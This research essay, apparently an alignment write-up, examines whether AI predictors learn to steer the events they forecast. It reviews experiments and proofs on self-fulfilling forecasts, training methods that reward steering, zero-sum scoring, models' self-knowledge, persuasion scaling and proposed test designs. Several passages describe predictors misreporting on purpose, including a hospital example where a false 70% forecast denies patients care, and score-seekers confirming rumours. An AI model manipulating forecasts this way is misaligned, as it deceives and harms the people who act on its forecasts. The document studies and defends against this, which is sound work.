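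Kosoy's predictor picks each forecast at random in proportion to its estimate, so if it estimates a 70% chance of A, it forecasts A in 70% of rounds. Kosoy chose this rule with large predictions in mind, such as the text of a president's next inauguration speech. A predictor can't list a probability for every possible speech, and the single likeliest speech would be very unlike a typical one, so the practical option is to draw one at random.

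Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of 50% and no strong opinion. Its first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | New estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 67% |
| 2 | B | B | 50% |
| 3 | A | A | 60% |
| 4 | A | B | 50% |

Each forecast that comes true makes the learner more likely to repeat it. The two forecasts differ only in that a forecast of A occasionally fails, as in round 4, and a forecast of B never does. Kosoy's proof sketch relies on this difference. If the learner settled at forecasting B in a share s of rounds, with s below 1, then B would happen in a share s + 0.01(1 − s). That is more than s, so the learner would raise its estimate for B, which means it had not settled. It can therefore settle only at forecasting B in every round.

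The drift can be extremely slow. A learner that weights all past rounds equally changes its estimate less and less as rounds accumulate. Averaged over many runs, its estimate for A would still be about 44% after a million rounds, and would take more than 10^30 rounds to fall to 25%. If developers retrained the learner from scratch on each new batch of rounds, the estimate would reach 25% after about 69 batches. The results of a million-round experiment with the first kind of learner would mostly reflect chance outcomes in the early rounds.

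This learner ends up in a perfectly predictable world, but it doesn't choose its forecasts to bring that about. Suppose that forecasts of B failed 2% of the time and forecasts of A still failed 1% of the time. The learner would settle at forecasting A in two thirds of rounds, because failed forecasts of A and B would then be equally common, and 98.7% of its forecasts would come true. Forecasting A every time would raise this to 99%, but its learning rule doesn't move it toward that improvement.

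### Which training methods reward steering

Other training methods produce the same kind of drift if they adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several, including repeated retraining, which took the forecast for the newspaper's bank from 30% to the fixed point at 10%. Gradient descent on live outcomes moves the forecast towards the same point in smaller steps, because each update shifts it towards the latest outcome.

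Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges under the Brier score if it starts close enough to the fixed point and the influence slope there is below 1. Their proof uses the event's true probability at each step. For a predictor that sees only one random outcome at a time, they cite a similar result by other researchers.

If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the predictor reaches. The newspaper bank's 60% fixed point has a slope of about 1.2, so retraining moves the forecast away from it. A predictor that starts at 59% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends at 90%. An observer who saw only the second predictor might wrongly conclude that it was trying to cause a bank run.

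*No-regret learning*, in which a learner's average shortfall against some rival shrinks to zero, can also lead to accurate forecasts. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse, the rival forecasts f(p), the true probability that follows when the learner publishes forecast p, and both are scored on the same outcomes. Under the Brier score, the expected shortfall in each round is (p − f(p))², so the learner can eliminate it only by becoming accurate. It may still move back and forth between fixed points, where p = f(p).

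However, the name "no-regret" doesn't guarantee this, because other researchers measure regret against the score the learner could have earned by publishing a different forecast. By that measure, a learner has no regret only if it approaches the best-scoring forecast.

A prediction market can also come close to a fixed point if no trader has much influence on the price. Oesterheld and colleagues model the market's forecast as a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. With the Brier score and an influence slope of 0.4, a trader with 1% of the weight gains so little from influence that its best forecast is within 0.2 percentage points of the true probability. If one trader has most of the weight, the market's forecast can be much less accurate.

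Methods that compare the scores of different published forecasts reward steering. For example, a developer could publish many random forecasts, record the average score that follows each, and have the predictor always give the one with the best average. In the light game with the reader in 40% of rounds, this leads the predictor to forecast 0% instead of the correct 30%. *Policy gradients*, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, can reward the same forecast, as can a search over training settings that keeps the one with the highest total score.

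These methods need a lot of trial and error. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the best-scoring forecast is usually much harder to find than a fixed point, because finding it requires exploring how the world responds to every possible forecast. A training method can therefore reward steering before the predictor has learned to do it well.

These results help settle the exchange between Lukas Finnveden and John Maxwell about online and offline training. Maxwell doubted that gradient descent would search for fixed points even online, because it fits existing data without accounting for what its forecasts would cause. Finnveden replied that it wouldn't need to account for this, because in online training the forecasts have already influenced the outcomes it fits.

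Finnveden also warned that developers might think they were doing ordinary supervised learning, in which each question has one right answer, when their method had become closer to reinforcement learning. Maxwell accepted the point about reinforcement learning and explained that the original argument was about supervised learning.

Finnveden and Maxwell were both partly right. As Finnveden expected, training on live outcomes can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, or fixed points. But if gradient descent treats those outcomes as given, as Maxwell said it does, it does not favour one fixed point over another. An algorithm that "just tries things until something works" would favour the best-scoring forecast, which usually isn't a fixed point, although Finnveden expected such an algorithm to look for fixed points too.

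Maxwell raised another possibility that these proofs don't cover. A fixed record might include the predictor's own past forecasts and what followed them. A predictor trained on that record could learn that its forecasts affect events, even though it could no longer change anything in the record.

### Selecting the best of several copies

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when developers add selection to an ordinary learner. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they wanted to know which changes to training reveal it. They kept their "unit tests" simple so that a learner should easily act on the incentive if its training reveals it.

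In one test, a predictor forecasts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the honest forecast for each is zero. The first number always has the same variance. The second normally varies too, but it is exactly zero in any round that follows a forecast above 0.5 for the first.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A false forecast just above 0.5 for the steady number adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces it by 1 in the next. A predictor that keeps making this forecast averages a total error of about 1.25 per round, compared with 2 for an honest predictor.

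Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the false forecast. Gradient descent adjusts each forecast to reduce the error in the current round, and the false forecast increases that error.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learning rates. They didn't change how they measured error, but large populations now often learned the false forecast. If one learner's forecast drifts above 0.5 by chance, its errors fall, and selection copies that learner. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

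The experiment shows that selecting among versions of a predictor can produce steering even if the method by which each version learns does not produce it. A newspaper that tries several versions of its AI for a year each and keeps the best would be selecting in a similar way.

Another test used a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again often produced cooperation.

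Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, also failed this test in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection between copies. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −0.5. It credited its current move with a reward that its previous move had earned. These failures required a special starting state, without which the learner always learned to defect. Still, they show that setting a learner to ignore the future may not be enough to make it do so.

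To reduce these failures, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the later benefit of one learner's actions went to another. In most settings, this brought the failures down to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

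Another experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units, predicted which article each user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. These effects were part of the simulation, so even the ordinary recommender changed its audience.

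Over 20 trials, selecting recommenders for accuracy improved predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users shift sooner. Rotating the recommenders between audiences did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think rotation may be unsuitable here because the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for another.

One finding seems to support the late view. Recommenders that were less than 60% accurate changed their audiences less with selection than without it, and only those above 60% changed them more. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. But accuracy is a poor measure of strength here, because changing an audience makes it easier to predict. The recommenders above 60% may have been accurate partly because their audiences had already changed. In any case, a network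 this small is harmless, so the threshold was well within the range that researchers can test safely.

No one seems to have published a replication of these tests. The results remain early evidence about a few learning algorithms in environments designed to make steering easy.

### An adviser that gains by misreporting

A predictor can also influence outcomes by changing which action someone takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) starts from the two-action example that Boeken and colleagues adapted. The predictor forecasts a 20% chance of success for an action whose real chance is 50%, so that the reader will instead take one with a 25% chance. This gives the predictor a better expected score than honest forecasting would, under both the logarithmic and Brier scores.

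Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose the risk for one type of patient is 90% without that care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. The hospital could ask for separate forecasts with and without the care, but the predictor could then forecast a 90% risk without it and a higher risk with it. The patients would again go without the extra care, and the predictor's expected Brier penalty would be 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get for honest forecasts.

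Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each one on how much it beats the others. Suppose there are two, with forecasts p₁ and p₂ for the action that the reader takes, and that action's true chance of success is q. Under the Brier score, the first predictor's expected reward is

(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q) − (p₁ − q)² − q(1 − q) = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) cancels, so neither predictor gains when the reader takes a more predictable action. One predictor's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the competition *zero-sum*.

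In the two-action example, suppose both predictors forecast 20% for the better action. The reader takes the worse action, and both predictors get zero. Either one could do better by forecasting the true 50%. If the reader uses the more favourable forecast for each action, the reader then takes the better action, and the honest predictor gains 0.09, which the other loses.

Hudson proves that, with this scoring and this way of reading the forecasts, the reader takes the best action in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor can raise its score by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true chances. They can still misreport somewhat about actions the reader doesn't take, since nobody scores those forecasts.

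A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

Hudson then tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose actions that looked good according to the forecasts. In the first experiment, Hudson trained some models on their own accuracy and others on a zero-sum score.

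The models trained on their own accuracy became the most accurate about the actions that the decision-maker took, so a test that checked only those forecasts would have ranked them first. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. At the same point, the decision-maker's benefit levelled off, while it kept rising with the zero-sum models. Hudson explains that the misreporting reinforced itself because once a forecast for some action was badly wrong, the model scored better if the decision-maker didn't take that action, so training pushed the model to make the action look even worse.

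The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to misreport, and Hudson compared three ways of retraining it. One had the model compete against an identical copy of itself. Another used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed. The third removed the training signal that passed through the decision-maker's choice, which is like going back to historical data.

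All three reduced the misreporting. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the signal, because the two methods change the model in nearly the same way. Competition between two different forecasts reduced misreporting faster and by more. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help, because the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision-maker takes the action they disagree about. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) suggested instead that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training.

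Hudson deliberately ran the training signal through the forecast's effect on the decision-maker. Each update used information about how a small change in the forecast would change the decision and, in turn, the model's score. A real predictor would have to discover both effects for itself. The experiments show that even a very small network learns to steer decisions when training rewards steering this directly, and that better training can remove this behavior. They don't show how often ordinary training would provide such a reward. In one variation, Hudson first trained the models on historical data, but this made no major difference to the results once training began to reward misreporting.

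### How steering could arise without a direct reward

Developers would rarely build in such a signal on purpose. Hudson lists four other ways that steering could arise:

1. The model searches through possible forecasts and chooses one by its expected score. Its developers may have designed it to do this, or it may have learned to.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects between models, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
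3. A model trained only on historical data carries its pursuit of accuracy over to a setting where it can influence the outcome.
4. Developers build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradients at all.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments provide direct evidence for selection between models, and their Q-learning result shows that other learning rules can fail too. A model that searches by expected score and knows the response function will, by definition, steer the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations show how far its forecasts would then be from the truth. It remains uncertain whether training would make a model search this way if nobody designed it to.

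Langosco's argument depends on how predictors generalise from historical data, and there is very little evidence about this. Hudson's models can't provide it, because they began to misreport only when training rewarded it. A suitable experiment would train a predictor only on past events, let its forecasts affect new events without further training, and check whether it began to steer them. Language models are the natural candidates, since they can learn about self-fulfilling prophecies without ever having made one.

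### Language models as forecasters

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language model steers outcomes that its own forecasts affect. In June 2026, Heitzig still described it as possible "at least in principle" for a scored predictor to choose between self-fulfilling answers.

Evan R. Murphy and others ran an early experiment on whether fine-tuned language models steer the text they are writing. They expected these models to plan beyond the next word because developers fine-tune them on whole answers. But a model that plans its own text doesn't necessarily plan to change events outside it, so this kind of test can't settle whether a forecaster would steer the events it predicts.

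Researchers have begun to train language models as forecasters with reinforcement learning. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewards a model according to how events turned out. The paper measures the value of the model's forecasts by converting them into hypothetical bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Nobody places these bets, so they can't move the market.

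*AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model on a replay of past events. The model forecasts each event from several dates before the outcome was known, searches the evidence available at the time, and receives a score for each forecast under a proper scoring rule. This gives it a lot of practice at forecasting but doesn't train it to influence events.

Other developers are moving to training on outcomes that are not yet known. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a system called FutureWorld has a model forecast the answers to open questions and rewards it once the questions are resolved. If the developers also published the forecasts in time for people to act on them, this kind of training could start to reward the model for influencing the outcomes.

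Whether it did would depend on how the method compares forecasts. *AlphaBet* uses GRPO, a technique that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. In the light game, with the reader in 40% of rounds, the model might produce two forecasts, 20% and 30%.

If the developer publishes each forecast in its own round, the 20% forecast gets an average penalty of 0.196 and the 30% forecast gets 0.210, so training favours the 20% forecast, which steers the outcome. If the developer instead publishes one of the two at random and scores both on the same outcome, the average penalties are 0.208 and 0.202, so training favours the correct forecast of 30%. Both forecasts face the same uncertainty about that outcome, so it cancels out of the comparison, as in Hudson's zero-sum score.

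A real event happens only once, so a developer who compares several forecasts of it usually scores them on the same outcome. A simulator can replay the event for each forecast. This would give a language model an incentive to steer the outcome, which it might not have had in training on real events. Experimenters studying a particular forecaster therefore need to copy how its developers compare forecasts as well as how they score them.

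## Telling a missing incentive from a missing ability

Suppose a predictor trained only on past events plays the light game and gives the correct 30% in every round. There are four possible reasons, and each has a different implication for a stronger predictor trained in the same way:

- Training gave it no reason to steer. The stronger predictor will have no reason either, provided nothing in its training adds one.
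- It could not work out how its forecast would affect the light. The stronger predictor probably can, so it may steer.
- The game offered it nothing to gain. Even a perfect steerer gives the correct forecast when the fixed point is 50% and the slope is below 0.5. A pass in such a game is no evidence about any predictor.
- It recognised the test and held back, which a stronger predictor would probably do better.

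A predictor's failure to steer its readers is reassuring only if it lacks the incentive rather than the ability, and developers can create that incentive without noticing. Bengio and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common last stage in training language models, rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. A predictor that passed every steering test after training on a fixed dataset may therefore gain an incentive to influence readers when its developers add this stage to make it more helpful.

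### Honest reporters and score-seekers

The newspaper's AI, trained on a century of bank records, could have learned to report its estimate of the probability of a run, as an honest reporter would, or to report whichever number has the best expected score, as a score-seeker would. The AI's answer can't change the outcomes in old records, so under a proper scoring rule the honest probability has the best expected score. Both rules therefore give the same answers and have the same training loss on these records, and adding more records of this kind can't distinguish them.

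Seeking the best score and reporting honestly can lead to different forecasts once people read them. Rubi and Johannes describe a question with two self-fulfilling answers, an 80% or a 30% chance of some event. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.16 for the 80% forecast and 0.21 for the 30% forecast, so a score-seeker choosing between them picks 80%. An honest reporter could give either forecast and needs some other way to choose.

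Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter rather than the score-seeker, because the honest reporter's rule is simpler. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-seeker must also calculate which report will score best. During training, the best-scoring report is always the original estimate, so a model that skips this calculation does equally well.

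How much simpler the honest rule is depends on what else the model contains. If Langosco is right that a general predictor makes thousands of small decisions to improve its accuracy, it already has a way to choose whatever scores best. Honesty might then require an exception for the final answer, which could make the score-seeking rule simpler than the honest one.

The honest rule is also incomplete when forecasts affect outcomes. If the newspaper's AI intends to print 30%, its estimate of the chance of a run should be 24.6%, but if it prints 24.6%, its estimate should be lower still. It has to either ignore the effect of printing or search for a number that stays correct once printed. That search also adds complexity, and it was just as useless during training. The simplicity argument therefore favours a predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts, and its public forecasts will often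 be slightly wrong. If developers correct those errors by training on live outcomes, honest reporting and score-seeking will no longer do equally well on the training data.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly such data could outweigh simplicity. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight in training, and the score-seeker needs ten extra bits, which puts it at an initial disadvantage of about a thousand to one. Suppose also that training compares models by their total logarithmic score in the light game, with the reader in 40% of rounds. The average loss is 0.881 bits a round for a forecast of 30% and 0.835 for the best-scoring forecast, about 15%, so the score-seeker makes up its ten bits in a little over 200 rounds. Real training doesn't weigh models this neatly, and gradient descent that treats outcomes as given would not reward the score-seeker at all. But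 we can't rely on a preference for simplicity once training compares the scores that different published forecasts earn.

Rubi Hudson, one of the pair, was later less hopeful about fixed records. In a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson was unsure how training only on data that forecasts never affect could produce incentives that carry over properly to forecasts that do affect events. Hudson suggested mixing in decision problems where a forecast can sway a simple AI decision-maker, and thought older models could probably generate many good examples. Training would then include cases where honest reporters and score-seekers behave differently.

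Experimenters also can't use past records to tell apart two kinds of score-seeker, which Rubi and Johannes distinguish by when they aim for accuracy. One aims for the best expected score at the moment it answers, while the other aims for its answer to look accurate once the outcome is known, so it will use any later opportunity to make an earlier forecast come true. Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts a 90% chance of a run in March, and halfway through the month an editor asks it whether a rumour about the bank is true. The second kind of predictor has an incentive to confirm the rumour. Experimenters would miss this if they asked one question and then recorded the outcome, so they should sometimes ask a follow-up question whose answer could still affect the result.

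### Whether a predictor recognises itself

A predictor can't plan around the effects of its forecasts unless its model of the world represents those forecasts. Hubinger and Maxwell disagreed about whether training would lead a predictor to identify itself with that representation. Maxwell thought current learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data and would give the representation no special status.

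Hubinger argued that training would favour a model that uses the same machinery to predict and to model itself. Maxwell compared this with expecting a compression program to shrink its own source code to almost nothing because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that training favours a short description of the model rather than of the data. In a system like GPT-2, an early language model, training produces nearly all of the prediction machinery, so a second copy would make the description longer.

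Maxwell then proposed hiding some of the numbers inside a trained network and asking the network to predict them from the others. Maxwell expected it to do terribly, although the numbers are part of the network. Hubinger thought this was the wrong task, because a model can predict its own answers without being able to predict its internal numbers.

By the end, Maxwell accepted that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, but not that this would lead it to recognise itself. Someone who sees a stapler on Monday and another like it on Tuesday can expect both to work the same way without concluding they are the same stapler. Hubinger still thought pressure towards simple models would remove the separation.

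A predictor can model itself well without steering. Suppose the newspaper's AI uses its own machinery to guess that the newspaper will print 20%, and so forecasts a 15.8% chance of a run. To steer, it would also have to compare what would happen if the newspaper printed 10%, 50% or 100%, and choose its answer based on the results. Even a predictor that fully recognises itself may have no reason to do this. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same distinction, since they want their predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing answers because of those effects.

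### What language models know about their own outputs

Recent experiments bear on Hubinger's claim that a model has special access to its own predictions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it. But Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about language with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences, and found that each model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The survey describes the evidence as mixed.

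*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models without any special training generally predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021 across the tasks). In one task, a model had to predict, without reasoning in writing, which word would come at a given position, from first to tenth, in an answer it hadn't yet written. GPT-5.2 could also predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, and this prediction was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answer was.

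Models seem much worse at describing their general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured, for each exam subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

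Across all the evaluations, the correlation between the models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When they saw the same questions but predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, those predictions correlated better with their own behaviour, at 0.28. The average of the other models' self-predictions had a higher correlation still, at 0.35. The largest and newest models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

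A predictor can be good at predicting its own outputs simply because it resembles itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models were better at predicting models similar to them, but had no further advantage when predicting themselves, which fits Maxwell's staplers. The paper itself concludes that models do model themselves better than they model others, because they share their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

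These experiments tested what models know about their own answers, not about how readers would respond. They are still evidence against relying on a predictor to say whether it would steer. Blandfort and Pawar found that, on evaluations where a high rate of the tested behaviour was harmful, models' estimates of their own rate were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Training a model on its own record taught it to predict that kind of behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

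### Self-fulfilling forecasts without self-knowledge

A predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts even without representing itself as a predictor. Maxwell later described several ways this could happen.

Suppose a newspaper's AI believes that the predictions of some forecasting machine always come true, though nobody knows how the machine works. The AI makes its own forecast by drafting a story about the coming month and revising it until it is consistent. In the first draft, the machine announces a 30% chance of a bank run, and depositors respond in a way that makes the chance 24.6%. Because the AI believes the machine is never wrong, it changes the announcement to 24.6%. That changes how depositors respond, so the AI keeps revising until the announced chance and the resulting chance are both 10%. If the AI then reports 10%, it has found a fixed point without recognising the machine as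 itself.

Maxwell conceded that revision might not always produce a self-fulfilling story, because fixing one part of a story can spoil another. But self-fulfilling stories would be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find them. The type of search also affects which one it finds. Suppose the newspaper prints a fixed point. If it prints 10%, the likeliest outcome is no run, and if it prints 90%, the likeliest outcome is a run, each with a probability of 90%. If it prints 60%, no outcome is more than 60% likely. A search for the single likeliest story would therefore favour the more predictable fixed points, much as a score-seeker would.

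A predictor might also try to simulate itself but underestimate its own computing power. The simulated predictor then simulates a smaller one, and so on, until the innermost one crashes and publishes nothing. If the chance of a run is 20% when no forecast is published, the next predictor up predicts 20% and the one above it predicts 15.8%. Each further level moves the forecast closer to 10%, as with the two newspapers' oracles.

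The third way requires only that impatient users keep asking the same question, say every morning. Each time, the predictor takes into account how people reacted to its previous answer. The answer changes from day to day until it settles. Abram Demski noted in the earlier discussion that a predictor able to foresee some of this process would skip ahead, so more of the changes would happen inside its calculations and fewer where users could see them.

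A self-fulfilling forecast doesn't show that a predictor models its own influence, and a predictor can still make such forecasts when it has no information about itself.

### How much a pass should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the value of a null result. Start with a 50% chance that a training method produces a tendency to steer, and suppose that a predictor without the tendency passes the test 99% of the time. The other 1% are false alarms. If s is the chance that a predictor with the tendency would show it in this test, the chance that the tendency exists after a pass is

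(1 − s) / ((1 − s) + 0.99).

| Chance that a tendency would show | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 80% | 17% | 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 99% |

If a predictor with the tendency would show it only 5% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence that the tendency is absent. A failure is still strong evidence that it is present, because a failure is five times as likely with the tendency as without it. This is one reason to run tests that are easy to run on weak predictors, even if nobody would trust a pass.

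Repeating a poor test doesn't necessarily improve it. If the 5% comes from luck that varies from one test to the next, ten passes lower the chance of a tendency to about 40%. But if 95% of weak predictors can't work out their effect on readers, those predictors will pass all ten tests for the same reason, and the chance stays at about 50%.

Experimenters can improve the test by finding out why s is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor can work out its influence and, if it can, a 50% chance that the game offers it a noticeable gain, so s is 5%. If experimenters can raise both chances to 90%, s becomes 81%, and passing the new test once is stronger evidence than passing the original ten times.

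The 17% in the table is the chance that the predictor they tested has the tendency. If there is a 20% chance that a stronger predictor acquires the tendency when the weak one lacks it, perhaps in the way Langosco describes, the chance that the stronger predictor has it is about 33%.

### Checking the test and the ability

To find out whether the game can reveal steering, experimenters can run it on a predictor they have trained to steer. This is a *positive control*, a case in which they know the effect is present. The networks that Hudson trained to misreport suggest how to build one. If the test finds no steering in the control either, there is a problem with the game or the measurement.

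Other AI researchers check their tests like this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely, tested its main statistic in simulations before using it on any model. One simulation contained no effect and another contained an effect of known size. The test had to raise few false alarms, detect the planted effect, and give a larger reading for a larger effect.

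Experimenters could run a similar test in the light game by having the control steer in only some rounds. With the reader in 40% of rounds, a control that always steers forecasts 0%, and one that steers a quarter of the time forecasts 22.5% on average. The correct forecast is 30%, so a measurement that can't distinguish 22.5% from 30% can miss partial steering.

A positive control can itself fail. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers removed a signal inside small language models that should have helped them predict particular concepts, then checked whether a test detected the removal. It did in 79% of cases in one setting and in all cases in another. In two further settings, the removal sometimes damaged other predictions more than the intended ones. This happened in 19% of cases in one setting and 93% in the other. Experimenters should therefore confirm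 that a trained steerer moves the outcome before relying on it. In the light game, that means checking that the light comes on in about 18% of rounds instead of 30%.

A successful control confirms that the game and the measurement work, but not that the predictor under test can steer, because the control may have learned to steer in its own training. Experimenters need to test the predictor's ability separately, by asking it what readers would do after seeing various forecasts that someone else publishes. It has no reason to distort its answers if nobody acts on them.

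*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond to the materials in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

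An experimenter has to measure the right quantity. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three smaller language models simulate 59,508 people in an experiment on climate messages across 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those from simple statistical models. But when Li and Ji calculated how much each message changed people's answers, the language models' errors were about twice as large, averaging around nine percentage points. Choosing prompts because they produced realistic answers often made these errors worse.

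To steer an outcome, a predictor needs to know how much changing its forecast would change that outcome. It might know that about a quarter of depositors usually withdraw but have no idea whether printing a forecast of 70% instead of 30% would alter that share. The experimenter should therefore compare the predictor's estimates of this influence slope with the slope measured in real readers. For a bank run, the estimates also have to be about what readers do, not just their attitudes. Li and Ji found that when they reversed the persuasive force of a message, the models generally lowered its predicted effect on attitudes, but their predictions about behaviour showed no consistent pattern.

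A predictor that overestimates its influence is easier to catch steering than one that estimates it correctly. In the game where the only correct forecast is 60%, suppose the slope is 0.2 but a steerer believes it is 0.4. It publishes 80% instead of 63.3%. Its expected penalty is 0.256, higher than the 0.24 for the correct forecast, but its attempt to steer is obvious. So a predictor with the incentive to steer might be caught steering in a test before it has the skill to profit from it.

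### Crossing incentive with ability

A two-by-two experiment can separate incentive from ability more directly. Experimenters start with four copies of the same model. They train two in games where influencing the outcome improves the score, and the other two only on a fixed record. One copy in each pair also gets extra training in how people respond to messages.

That extra training is feasible. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 26% better than the original model's did. Because the responses were already recorded, this training teaches a model about readers without rewarding it for influencing them. Experimenters can also raise a model's ability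 by describing the readers and their likely reactions in the prompt.

All four copies then play a new game in which a predictor can score better by influencing the outcome, such as the one with a correct forecast of 60%, a slope of 0.4 and a best-scoring forecast of 80%. The table shows two sets of invented results.

| Copy | Average forecast if the incentive is missing | Average forecast if ability brings steering with it |
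|---|---|---|
| Fixed record | 60% | 60% |
| Fixed record, extra training about readers | 60% | 74% |
| Rewarded for influence | 64% | 64% |
| Rewarded for influence, extra training about readers | 79% | 79% |

The copy rewarded for influence and trained about readers is the positive control, and it steers in both cases. The copy trained on a fixed record, with extra training about readers, tests whether the incentive or the ability is missing. If it stays at 60% while the control reaches 79%, lack of skill is a poor explanation, and the most likely remaining explanation is that it has no incentive to steer. If it moves to 74%, a model trained only to predict the past has begun to steer once it understood its readers, as Langosco expected. The copy with neither kind of extra training would have passed a test for steering in both cases.

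Incentive and ability are hard to separate completely, because a model that earns better scores through influence also gets practice at influencing. Its training games should therefore use different readers and response functions from the final test, and experimenters should directly measure what all four copies know about readers. The extra training should also exclude records of forecasters who profited from influencing events, because a model might learn to imitate them.

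The experiment needs at least two levels of ability, but experimenters could train the fixed-record copies to five levels of skill at predicting readers. If those copies' forecasts stay at 60% throughout while the rewarded copies' forecasts move steadily towards 80%, the experimenters have a trend to extrapolate instead of a single passed test. If the fixed-record copies' forecasts start to move only at the highest level, the experimenters have found where the tendency begins, in a game where it can do no harm.

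## Persuasion as a measure of how far forecasts can move their readers

In the light game, the experimenter decides how strongly a forecast affects the light. Outside the game, a predictor can steer events only as far as people respond to what it publishes. Few researchers have measured this response directly, but since 2024 several teams have measured how far AI systems can change people's minds in an argument, in experiments with more than 100,000 people. If persuasiveness grew steadily as models improved, developers might be able to use that trend to estimate when a predictor's forecasts would become dangerous.

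### How persuasive chatbots have become

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of model size, tested single written messages in a survey of 25,982 US adults. The 720 messages were written by 24 language models and covered ten American political issues. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and on the fitted trend, making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points. But Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models, did not do significantly better than a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed to gain mainly by writing coherent text that stayed on topic. The best models already did this every time, so the researchers expected further growth in size to add little.

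Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with UK adults about 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. The later stages of training could matter more than a tenfold increase in compute, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

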